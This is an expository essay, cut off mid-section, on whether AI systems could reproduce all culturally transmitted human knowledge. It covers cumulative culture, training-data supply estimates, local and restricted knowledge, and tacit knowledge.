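# Whether AI systems could reproduce all culturally transmitted human knowledge

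## What does it mean to reproduce all culturally transmitted knowledge?

Culturally transmitted knowledge is the facts, methods, skills and norms that people get from others through speech, writing, teaching or demonstration, rather than from their genes or their own unaided discovery. For nearly everyone, it includes the distance to the Moon, since very few people have measured it. It also includes long division, how to gut a fish, and the rule about who speaks first at a funeral. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text and then generate new text. Some researchers and company leaders say that such systems have already taken in nearly all of this knowledge, or will within a few years. Others deny it. People in this argument often mean different things by "all" and "reproduce", so part of their apparent disagreement is about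 definitions.

### Knowledge that accumulates

In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that they acquire from others by social transmission. This broad definition includes first names and hat fashions as well as metallurgy. Cumulative culture is narrower, and builds up through what the psychologist Michael Tomasello called the "ratchet effect". Somebody invents a crude version of a tool or practice, later users improve it, and others adopt the improved version and keep it, perhaps unchanged for generations, until somebody improves it again. The name refers to the way a ratchet turns in only one direction, as earlier gains are not lost.

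Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduced the competing definitions to four conditions: an individual or group changes its behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the cycle repeats to produce further improvements. Meerkats fail the last condition. Pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs supplied by experimenters, but no further improvements follow. Homing pigeons seem to meet all four. When experimenters repeatedly replaced the experienced bird in a pair with a naive one, over five "generations", the chains ended up flying shorter routes than birds without the swaps. Repeated improvement through social learning may therefore not be uniquely human. But human culture produces things that no individual could invent alone, a point that Mesoudi and Thornton take from the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the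 biologist Peter Richerson.

The stock example is manioc, or cassava, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release hydrogen cyanide when people eat them. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints at length a chapter in which the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process the root. They scrape, grate and wash it, which separates the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but the fibre and starch must sit for two more days before baking. The work takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day.

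Suppose one woman had to work out from scratch how to make cassava safe to eat. The obvious test is taste, and plain boiling removes the bitterness and prevents the vomiting. But boiling, baking or frying fresh roots usually leaves half the cyanide or more, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*, probably because heat disables the plant enzymes that would otherwise break the poison down. The harm from the remaining cyanide (goitre, nerve damage, paralysis of the legs) comes after years of meals that tasted fine, so she would have little reason to connect it to the cassava.

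Trying the steps one at a time would mislead her as well. Fogarty and Hoyle (2026), in *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes*, assign rough values, which they stress are for demonstration, to four common steps. Peeling removes half the cyanide, boiling removes 45 per cent of what is present when it starts, a day's soaking removes 31 per cent, and grating alone removes nothing. Grating helps only by breaking open the cells so that soaking works better, removing an assumed 41 per cent instead of 31. Someone who tested grating by itself would see no benefit and drop it.

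Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, agree that a single person would struggle to invent the process, but they reject Henrich's further claim that people maintain it by copying on faith. They asked Darna Dufour, whose cyanide measurements Henrich relied on, whether the final rest changes the bread. She replied that fermentation gives it a sourdough taste and a bread-like texture, which people prefer. So the cooks may have a good reason for the wait, even if that reason isn't to remove toxins. Mercier and Morin admit that the preference could itself come from generations of eating bread made this way. On either account, Tukanoan cooks can teach the procedure without knowing the chemistry that makes it safe. A system that gave the steps correctly would have reproduced what the cooks teach, while the chemistry is separate knowledge that comes from other people.

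Most of what people teach one another is fairly ordinary, but it counts as culturally transmitted knowledge if people in fact learn it from others. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* reports that four-year-olds asked to build something very tall did not think of a tripod by themselves but could make one after an adult demonstrated it. An adult might well have thought of the tripod alone, but it still counts because the children learned it from someone else.

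### How a language model learns from text

Developers train a language model on a corpus, a very large collection of books, articles, websites and computer code. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this across the corpus. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that Google trained PaLM 2, a 2023 model with 340 billion weights, on 3.6 trillion tokens. An explainer from the University of Rochester estimates that a person would need tens of thousands of lifetimes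 to read the text used to train such a model. A much smaller round of training follows, using examples of good answers supplied by people.

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that learning to predict the next word teaches a system about the world once the model and the corpus are large enough. A model can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" by doing little more than counting, but it reduces its error across recipes, case notes and physics papers by picking up some of the structure that those texts describe. They add that vocabulary is also passed down. Nearly everyone easily learns number words that hardly anyone could have invented, so a model trained on ordinary prose picks up distinctions that earlier generations worked out, along with whatever facts the prose contains.

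A model's parametric knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone, without looking anything up. With retrieval, software searches the web or another store of documents while the system is answering, and gives the passages it finds to the model to use in its answer. The weights can't be relied on for tomorrow's ferry times, for example, because the timetable may be newer than the training data, but a system with retrieval can look them up on the operator's page.

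Recall from a model's weights and retrieval from documents also fail in different ways. A model working from its weights may make up what it doesn't know. Retrieval fails if nobody recorded the fact, the search misses it, or the model misreads the passage. The claim that AI has "absorbed" human knowledge is about weights, but people who say that AI can answer any question may be thinking of a model combined with a search engine. A good score for that combination is weak evidence of what the weights hold.

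### The readings of "reproduce" and "all"

Reproducing knowledge can mean storing it, stating it correctly on request, or applying it in a new case, and each is a stronger requirement than the one before. A library or a hard disk with a copy of the web stores knowledge but cannot answer questions. Someone who has passed a written driving test may still struggle to apply the rules at a roundabout.

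It is harder to distinguish stating knowledge from applying it in a machine than in a learner driver. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a system, now usually called Blockhead, that answered a judge's questions only by looking up good replies its programmers had stored for every question the judge might ask. Millière and Buckner argue against the sceptical hypothesis that language models work like this. They say models can recite long stretches of their training text, but can also blend patterns from it into new output. Testing application is still difficult in practice, because if the test case was already in the training data, a right answer may show only recall.

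Some philosophers would ask whether AI systems have knowledge at all. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) likens what neural networks have to "animal knowledge", Ernest Sosa's term for getting things right reliably without reflecting on how one does so. This section can leave that question open because coverage, the share of a stated body of knowledge that a system can reproduce correctly, depends on the system's output.

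"All" has an equally wide range of meanings. The narrowest version is all public text, roughly what anyone can read online. All recorded knowledge adds private archives, company files, unscanned books, and everything recorded in pictures, sound, video or data. The widest version is everything people teach one another, including what they pass on by talk and demonstration without recording it. Dufour's remark about the sourdough taste was recorded but not public while it was only in an email to Mercier and Morin, and their post made it public text. The table shows all the combinations for manioc bread.

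| | Contain it | State it correctly on request | Apply it in a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All public text** | Holds the published accounts of how Tukanoans make the bread | Lists the steps in order, with the two-day rest | Adapts the published steps to a variety that no article discusses |
| **All recorded knowledge** | Also holds researchers' private emails, field notes and film | Gives a detail that appears only in an unpublished notebook | Uses unpublished measurements to set the resting time for a new variety |
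| **Everything people teach one another** | Also holds what a cook shows a child and nobody writes down or films | Describes the texture that the child learns to look for | Judges whether this particular batch is ready to bake |

The system has to do more with each column to the right and needs more sources with each row down. For the bottom row there is nothing to read, so a system would have to infer the knowledge from related records or learn it in some way other than reading.

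### Who claims what

The claim has no standard wording, and different versions of it belong in different cells of the table. The University of Rochester explainer belongs near the top left because it describes the training text as essentially all the human writing available online. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports Elon Musk's remark that AI training has exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge". That sounds far broader, but he was talking about a shortage of training data.

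Jad Nohra claims, in a paper that has not been peer reviewed, that a single system can now "know" the whole of mathematics and that the rest of science should follow around 2030 (summarised in Downes 2026, *Measuring Science in Bits, Watts and Lifetimes*). He calls reasoning the last missing piece, so even on his account the right-hand column is not yet full. His claim also covers only recorded science, which leaves out most of what a child learns at home.

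Musk came closer to the bottom row in a 2026 interview with *The Economist*. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that AI will exceed the whole intelligence of humanity, including knowledge, behaviour and culture, within about five years. Forecasting that AI will surpass people does not quite commit him to a machine that could reproduce what every person teaches.

The essay *Generative AI has access to a small slice of human knowledge* rejects the widest reading outright. It opens with a herb-infused oil that the writer's father used to get from a practitioner of Siddha medicine in a Tamil village. Gökce Sahin grants that language models encompass a vast repertoire of cultural information but says that their outputs show only a narrow subset of cultural diversity, because the training data lean towards English-language and Western sources. She thus accepts much of the table's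 left-hand column but disputes the middle one. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) says that current systems have access to cultural transmission only "in a limited form", and counts institutions and practices as part of what people hand down. Shalizi (2026), in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls generative AI mechanised tradition but makes no claim about how much of the tradition it holds.

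### Neither general intelligence nor discovery

Several well-known forecasts predict how well AI will perform, although they sound like claims about how much knowledge it will cover. Forbes India's *Data centres to hold more intellectual capacity than humans by 2028* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that by the end of 2028 data centres could hold more intellectual capacity than human minds do. *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports Musk's prediction that AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. Both forecasts relate to artificial general intelligence, the usual name for a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Such performance is different from coverage, since a system might beat every living chemist at chemistry but be unable to describe how one village settles a grazing dispute, or recite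 every recorded custom and still plan badly.

A system's discoveries count towards coverage only if they are already part of culturally transmitted knowledge. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. As Brinkmann and colleagues recount, it rediscovered strategies that human players already used and then found better ones. The rediscovered strategies count towards coverage even though no person taught them to the program, because coverage concerns what a system can reproduce, not how it learned to do so. The better strategies were new, so at that point they were outside the body of culturally transmitted knowledge.

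Some of what AI systems discover can become part of human culture. After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, the quality of professional players' decisions, which had barely changed since 1950, rose suddenly. Players adopted some of the program's ideas and also began to find moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made. People now teach those moves to each other. Because human knowledge keeps growing, in Go partly through what AI discovers, a claim that AI covers "all" of it needs to specify a date.

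## How much human knowledge exists in a form that AI can learn from?

In January 2025, Elon Musk said that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge" and that this had happened "basically last year". *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he thought the models had consumed the entire internet, all books and every interesting video. This list can be checked, at least roughly.

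Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, had made a narrower claim a month earlier at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Dastin (2024) reports in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says* that he expected pre-training, the long first stage of next-token training, to end because computing power keeps growing and the data does not: "we have but one internet". The Decoder reports that he called this "peak data", and Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes him comparing data to a fossil fuel that has now run out. The comparison is loose, since developers can reuse a page after a model has trained on it. In these remarks, Sutskever was talking about the internet and did not equate it with human knowledge.

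### The stock of public text

The best-known estimate of how much public text exists comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The paper uses Google's index, which it puts at 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. Pages in Common Crawl, a free web archive on which most open training sets draw, average about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Together, these figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. Simulations that varied each input over its plausible range gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The range is wide mainly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

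As a cross-check, they also estimated the amount of text on the web from the number of internet users rather than the number of pages. Using the big platforms' user statistics, they estimated that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They scaled that figure by the number of internet users in other years and added up the results, which gave 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web, including the parts that search engines cannot reach.

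The table gives estimates from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), before any adjustment for quality. To compare images and video with text, they count one image, or one second of video, as about 30 tokens.

| Stock | Central estimate (trillions of tokens) | 95 per cent range (trillions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
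| Text on the whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images on the web | 300 | none given |
| Video on the web | 1,350 | none given |

Much of the text is not useful for training. Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They also assume that training on good text several times makes the stock equivalent to up to five times as much text. Together, these corrections give an "effective" stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because that figure counts repeats, the amount of distinct text is smaller, perhaps 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens, based on 10 to 40 per cent of the central estimate for the indexed web.

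On these numbers, Musk was probably wrong about 2024. Meta trained Llama 3, released that year, on 15 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate about 13 trillion for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, whose developers published no figure. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 3 per cent of the indexed web and between 7 and 30 per cent of the distinct text worth using. An undisclosed model of late 2024 may have used far more, but it would have needed more than three times as many tokens as Llama 3 to exhaust even the lowest estimate of that distinct text.

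He may have been early, though. The largest data sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged that trend with a projection from computing power and found that a single training run would use the whole effective stock in about 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The date is earlier if developers "overtrain", training a smaller model on more text than is ideal for the computing power used in training, so that the model needs less computation to run afterwards. Fivefold overtraining brings the date forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining would have brought it forward to 2025.

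These dates have been pushed back before. In the 2022 version of the paper, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They counted only about 10 trillion tokens of such text because they assumed that roughly half the mix had to come from books, scientific papers and other curated sources. They explain that later work showed carefully filtered web pages can do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that the finding about repeated passes raised it again by a factor of two to five. Similar findings could change the current forecast by as much.

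Later updates have changed these estimates little. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, kept the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, estimated that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year, and said that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. (At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would pass 290 trillion in 2027.) Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* repeats the forecast that the stock will be used up between 2026 and 2032, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets for several of their largest models. The forecast period has therefore begun, but outsiders can't tell whether any training run has used up the stock.

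Sutskever's claim that the data is not growing is better supported than Musk's. Villalobos and colleagues put the indexed web's growth at between 0 and 10 per cent a year, while demand more than doubles. Some of the new text also isn't human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. An AI-edited page may still contain something that only its human author knew, so the estimate doesn't mean that a quarter of the web's content comes from AI. But page counts increasingly overstate how much people are adding.

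### Running out of text without running out of knowledge

Training a model on every usable token of public text would not necessarily expose it to all human knowledge, or even all public knowledge.

Token counts measure how much people have written, including everything they repeat. A thousand pages explaining how to boil an egg contain a thousand times as many tokens as one page, but hardly any more knowledge. A model can learn most of what the web says about eggs from a small sample, so training on 10 per cent of the web may expose it to far more than 10 per cent of the facts there. But if only one page describes a village's irrigation rota, the model will miss it unless the sample includes that page.

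Developers can discard 60 to 90 per cent of web text when they filter it for quality, and some of what they discard may well be useful knowledge. Villalobos and colleagues say that there is no accepted measure of data quality, and adopt a working definition in which one data set is better than another if a model trained on it performs better. Performance here means predicting text and passing tests, and a page on a local irrigation rota helps with neither. A filter tuned for performance could therefore remove the page without changing the usual scores. Forecasters who say that the stock of text will be "fully utilised" do not count the discarded text as a loss. Most of it may be spam, but nobody has shown that all of it is.

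The proposed remedies for the data shortage would give models more text to train on, but would do much less to widen the range of human knowledge that text covers. Sutskever suggested that AI could generate new data, and Epoch AI thinks synthetic data (text that models write for other models to train on) is one reason developers are unlikely to run out before 2030. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes one version, in which a model rewrites human documents into more training text that is meant to stay faithful to them. This increases the supply of tokens, but a faithful rewrite adds no facts to the original. Mathematics and programming are different because software can check a model's new solutions and keep the correct ones, whereas it can't check a claim about how a village shares its water unless someone has already supplied the answer.

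It is uncertain how well synthetic data works even for training. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training, although mixing the two can speed up training. Sutskever has since argued, according to CTech, that the field should look for a more efficient principle of learning instead of gathering more data. A more efficient learner would get more out of the same text, which might help a lot with facts that appear only once or twice, but it would not help with knowledge that nobody has written down. A later section covers how much current models retain of what they read.

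### What lies outside the count

Musk's list included all books. Google, which has run the largest scanning programme, estimated in 2010 that the world held about 130 million distinct books, and said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million. Other libraries have scanned books too, so the share scanned is higher than a third, but tens of millions probably remain on paper only. Many of the scanned books are still in copyright, and the public can search them but can't read them in full.

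If the average book has 100,000 words, all 130 million books come to about 16 trillion tokens, or 3 per cent of the indexed web, so the missing ones hardly affect forecasts of when training data will run out. They matter more for coverage, because a local history or an out-of-print veterinary manual may be the only record of what it contains. Archives are harder to size than books because the institutions that keep letters, registers and court papers usually measure them in metres of shelving.

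Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens of text, about twice the central estimate for the indexed web. They don't expect developers to use much of it, because training on private messages would seriously violate privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, the writing is on average poorer than web text, and rival companies control different parts of it. Even if a developer got all of it, this would delay the date when training text runs out by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It is harder to guess how much knowledge the messages would add. Many probably cover only routine matters such as running late, but people also use messages to explain things like how the boiler works to a new colleague, and often no other written explanation exists.

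The estimate does not cover company files, such as maintenance logs, client records and the results of failed experiments. These are recorded knowledge in the sense of the last section, but public models have mostly not been trained on them. Retrieval can fill part of the gap by connecting a model to a company's files, though only the company's staff then get answers drawn from them. Whether "AI" covers that knowledge depends on whether the term means at least one system or a system that anyone can use.

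Some public text is also becoming unavailable for AI training. Rogelberg reports a study of 14,000 web domains used in common training sets, conducted by the Data Provenance Initiative, a research project led from MIT. It found that site owners had restricted AI companies' use of as much as 45 per cent of the material in some sets. These restrictions can't remove a page from a model that has already trained on it, so they mostly affect text published afterwards. Developers can also pay for access, and Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* describes licensing deals worth millions between publishers and companies such as OpenAI and Google.

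The last item on Musk's list was every interesting video. At 30 tokens a second, the 1,350 trillion tokens in the table correspond to about 1.4 million years of footage. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video together were not enough to prevent a shortage, while Epoch AI says that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more. The two estimates are hard to compare because there is no settled way to convert a second of video into an amount of text. Rogelberg relays a report that OpenAI staff transcribed podcasts and YouTube videos to obtain more training text. Transcripts leave out what a video shows, such as how a potter moves her hands. The next section, on tacit knowledge, discusses how much a model can learn from the footage itself.

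### Local knowledge and the languages that carry it

The knowledge discussed so far has at least been recorded. Deepak Varuvel Dennison, a PhD student at Cornell University according to CleanTechnica (2025), is more concerned with knowledge that hasn't been. His 2025 Aeon essay *Holes in the web*, which opens with his father's herb-infused oil, argues that huge amounts of human knowledge are missing from the internet and therefore from generative AI.

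The city of Bengaluru, in southern India, now floods in May and runs short of water in March. For centuries its water came from a chain of linked lakes maintained by communities such as the Neerugantis. They controlled the flow between the lakes, shared out the water, removed silt, cleared the feeder channels, and told farmers which crops would suit the year's rain. Distant dams, boreholes and crops that needed more water then made their work redundant, and builders covered some of the lakes with roads. People now trying to restore the lakes ask elderly Neerugantis for advice, because the community passes on this knowledge by word of mouth, in its own language, and it is not written down.

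According to Dennison, English makes up 44 per cent of the Common Crawl archive, while about 20 per cent of the world's people speak it. Hindi, spoken by 7.5 per cent, makes up only 0.2 per cent of the archive. Relative to the number of speakers, the archive therefore has about eighty times as much English as Hindi. Tamil, which has more than 86 million speakers, makes up 0.04 per cent.

A language's share of the web is a poor guide to how much of its speakers' knowledge a model could have read. Common Crawl is so large that Tamil's 0.04 per cent is still around 50 billion tokens, if Tamil pages are about as long as the rest. Many Indian engineers and doctors also write in English, so part of what Tamil speakers know is on English pages.

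The better argument is that some knowledge exists in one language only. Dennison cites a study of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, which counted 12,495 distinct uses and found that more than 75 per cent of them were known in just one local language. If so, reading more English would not help much. (Somebody must already have recorded those uses for the researchers to count them, so these particular ones are within reach. The uses that no ethnobotanist wrote down are not.)

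Tests of language models point the same way, although the clearest results are getting old. For BLEnD, a test published in 2024, Junho Myung and colleagues gathered questions and answers about everyday life from people in 16 countries and regions, such as what they eat at birthday parties and which sports children play at school. They then asked models these questions in 13 languages. GPT-4 did best, but its short-answer scores for different places varied by as much as 57 percentage points, and it did better on cultures with a large presence online. For places where people speak a language with little text online, such as Amharic or Hausa, models did better when the researchers asked in English. So models sometimes had information that they couldn't produce in the local language. Far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the 57-point difference is a poor guide to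 the size of the gap today.

Translating an existing test is easier than writing a new one, but a translated test may measure little local knowledge. Shivalika Singh and colleagues, who built Global MMLU in 2024 from a widely used set of English-language exam questions, found that 28 per cent of the questions depended on cultural knowledge. Among the questions that needed geographical knowledge, about 85 per cent concerned North America or Europe. A high score on a Tamil version would show that a model could answer questions about American history in Tamil, but not that it knew about local subjects such as the lakes of Bengaluru.

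Dennison's evidence refutes the claim that AI has learned everything people teach one another. It doesn't show that AI has learned only a "small slice", the phrase used in the essay's web address, because nobody has measured the whole. Counting tokens wouldn't settle the question either. The Indian organisation SEVA has documented more than 8,600 local farming and animal-keeping practices. At a thousand words each, they would come to about 11 million tokens, or roughly one part in 28 million of the effective stock of public text. People could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether it represents a negligible amount of knowledge or the agricultural knowledge of a region.

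### Knowledge that people choose not to share

Some knowledge is missing from the material AI can learn from because people deliberately restrict it. Firms keep trade secrets, and many communities teach certain songs, remedies or ceremonies only to people of a particular family, sex or stage of life. An outsider who collected such knowledge would break the norms about who may learn it, and those norms are also part of what the community hands down.

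In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for the use of Indigenous data. Under these principles, the use of the data should bring collective benefit to the people concerned, those people should have authority to control it, and users have duties of responsibility and ethics towards them. Most open-data rules, by contrast, are meant to make data easy for others to find and reuse. Under CARE, a community that wants its knowledge recorded and wants machines to learn from it may still refuse a particular company access.

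In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud and collected about 310 hours of labelled speech within ten days. It used this data to build its own speech-recognition system. It kept control of the recordings and licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori. Since the technology already works, other developers' access to the data seems to depend on the holders' permission rather than on better technology.

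Full coverage in the widest sense therefore depends partly on consent. A developer who respected every restriction would never achieve it. Ignoring the restrictions might give a developer more material, partly because anthropologists and museums have published things that the people concerned considered private, but it wouldn't provide data on ceremonies that nobody has recorded.

### How fast the gaps are closing

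The natural reply to Dennison is that the problem is temporary, because libraries are scanning their collections, software can transcribe and translate more languages every year, and AI companies can pay for whatever is left. Dennison anticipates this reply and grants that it might be technically possible to fix the problem with more diverse data.

Speech recognition and translation are expanding quickly to more languages. In 2023 Meta released speech-recognition models for about 1,100 languages, and in November 2025 it released a system for more than 1,600, out of the roughly 7,000 that people speak. Google Translate added 110 languages in a single update in June 2024, bringing its total to more than 240. Quality in the newest languages is often poor, but a few years ago most of them had no tool. Scanning books is slower. Google took 15 years to scan 40 million, and at that average rate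 the other 90 million would take more than 30 years, although a determined effort could presumably go faster.

Paying people to write looks impractical for enlarging the total stock of text, but much more practical for filling particular gaps. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, which is within a factor of ten of Common Crawl's size, and that their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Semafor reports that technology companies already look for people with writing skills or expert knowledge to produce training material. At the same speed and hours, one typist could write a thousand words on each of SEVA's 8,600 practices in about 15 months.

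Collecting the practices takes longer than typing them up, however. SEVA has averaged about 260 practices a year since 1992, with its founder, Perumal Vivekanandan, travelling from village to village. Dennison reports in Aeon that funders ask for proof that the practices work before supporting the project. Universities see little reason to do the testing, and some suggest that SEVA should pay for it. Better speech recognition would reduce the work after each visit, but somebody would still have to find the farmer and be welcome in the village.

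Even when a practice has been written down, an AI system may not pass it on. Dennison spoke to a senior figure behind a farming chatbot that serves more than 8 million farmers in four countries in Asia and Africa. The chatbot draws mostly on government advice and material from development organisations, which rely on research literature. Its designers know that this leaves out local practices that might be effective. They accept this because advice from a recognised source is easier to defend if a crop fails, so funding for scanning and transcription wouldn't change their decision.

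Conversations with chatbots may matter more than any collection programme. Hundreds of millions of people now describe their work, crops and relatives to chatbots, and Villalobos and colleagues mention users' messages as a possible source of training data. Where the companies' terms and users' choices allow training on those messages, the data will include some knowledge that nobody would have thought to publish. That knowledge will come mainly from people who use chatbots, and the elderly Neerugantis are presumably not heavy users.

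Some of the knowledge will be lost if no one records it soon. Dharan Ashok, the chief architect at Thannal, an Indian organisation that revives natural building methods, told Dennison he had hoped to learn to make a type of limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method died before Ashok could learn it.

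## Can AI acquire knowledge that people do not put into words?

Even if the last maker of Ashok's limestone-based brick had written out his method before he died, readers might not have been able to make it. A recipe gives the quantities and the order of the steps, but a brickmaker may also rely on how the mix feels, which he may be unable to describe. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. People pass much of it on by working side by side, so it is part of "everything people teach one another". If AI systems can't acquire it, the widest version of the coverage claim is false, however many books and languages developers add to the training data.

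### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. He was arguing against the view that skilled action consists of thinking of a rule and then obeying it, as if a good cook were always reciting recipes under his breath. Picking the right rule and applying it sensibly is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing that well also took a rule, the cook would need a rule for choosing the rule, then another for choosing that one, and would never start cooking. Ryle concluded that people can act intelligently without consulting a rule at all. (Some philosophers disagree. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to ride a bicycle is a kind of knowing that: the rider knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way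 to ride. But they don't claim that the rider could describe it, which is what matters here.)

Destin Sandlin, an experienced cyclist, tried a bicycle whose front wheel turns the opposite way to the handlebar. He understood the mechanism but at first could not ride it. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* recounts that he needed eight months of daily practice to learn to ride it, while his young son needed two weeks.

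The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick a familiar face out of a million without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that the claim is ambiguous. It might mean that people can't put the knowledge into words at the moment, that nobody ever could, or that people could describe any part of it but never all of it at once.

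Software can learn to recognise faces from labelled photographs even if nobody can tell it how. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote in a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM that AI moved from tasks people can explain to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge, once the web supplied enough labelled faces, voices and text.

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge "seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people don't write it down. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society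 and includes the rules of its language. Collins calls these weak, medium and strong tacit knowledge, respectively, by how much each resists being made explicit. Cycling through traffic draws on both somatic and collective knowledge, because it takes balance and an understanding of how other road users behave.

### Denning's argument

The computer scientist Peter Denning argues that machines can never acquire tacit knowledge. The title of his book, *Turing's Mistake* (Denning 2026), refers to Alan Turing's assumption that intelligence could exist in software without a body. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, quotes the book at length.

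1. Much human knowledge is tacit. Denning lists common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture.
2. A computer can work only on what exists in some physical encoding that it can recognise.
3. Nobody can encode tacit knowledge. People can't articulate it, and nobody knows what to measure in the body to reveal it.
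4. So no computer can acquire tacit knowledge, and making language models larger will not help.
5. Since human knowledge includes tacit knowledge, no computer will ever hold all of it.

Denning and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse make the last step explicit in a column for Communications of the ACM, where they call claims that language models will soon include all human knowledge "nonsense at face value". Their reasons include tacit knowledge and the existence of people whose circumstances keep them from expressing themselves. Denning supports the overall thesis with examples and an account of what computers are, not with experimental results.

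The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third, which conflates two claims. People often can't articulate what they know, but it doesn't follow that nothing can encode it. Kurt Fenstermacher argued in a 2005 abstract, reproduced in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*, that being unable to explain something does not mean nobody can represent it formally. For example, the weights of a trained face-recognition network encode how to tell faces apart, in a form that nobody, including its developers, can put into words.

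Language models also learn patterns of grammar and style that people use without being able to explain them. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", but few could state the rule. A model might have read about that rule, since linguists have described it, but no critic has written down everything that makes a paragraph sound like Jane Austen. A model can still produce a passable imitation because the patterns are present in her sentences, whether or not anyone has noticed them. Denning and Rousse think it unlikely that a machine could infer from text what people are unaware of knowing and so cannot write about. Models can do this for grammar, at least, because people use their knowledge of grammar whenever they write.

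Denning says that neural networks will develop "a form of machine tacit knowledge" that people cannot understand. This is hard to reconcile with the view that machines cannot have tacit knowledge because it cannot be encoded. He could consistently say that machines can have their own tacit knowledge but not ours, but he would then need to explain why human tacit knowledge leaves no usable trace in text, video or measurements. It may sometimes leave none, though how often varies a good deal between Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge.

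### Unsaid but sayable

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to.

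*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The successful laboratories had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Go-betweens could not pass on the skill unless they had built a laser themselves. On two occasions, scientists described trying and failing to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

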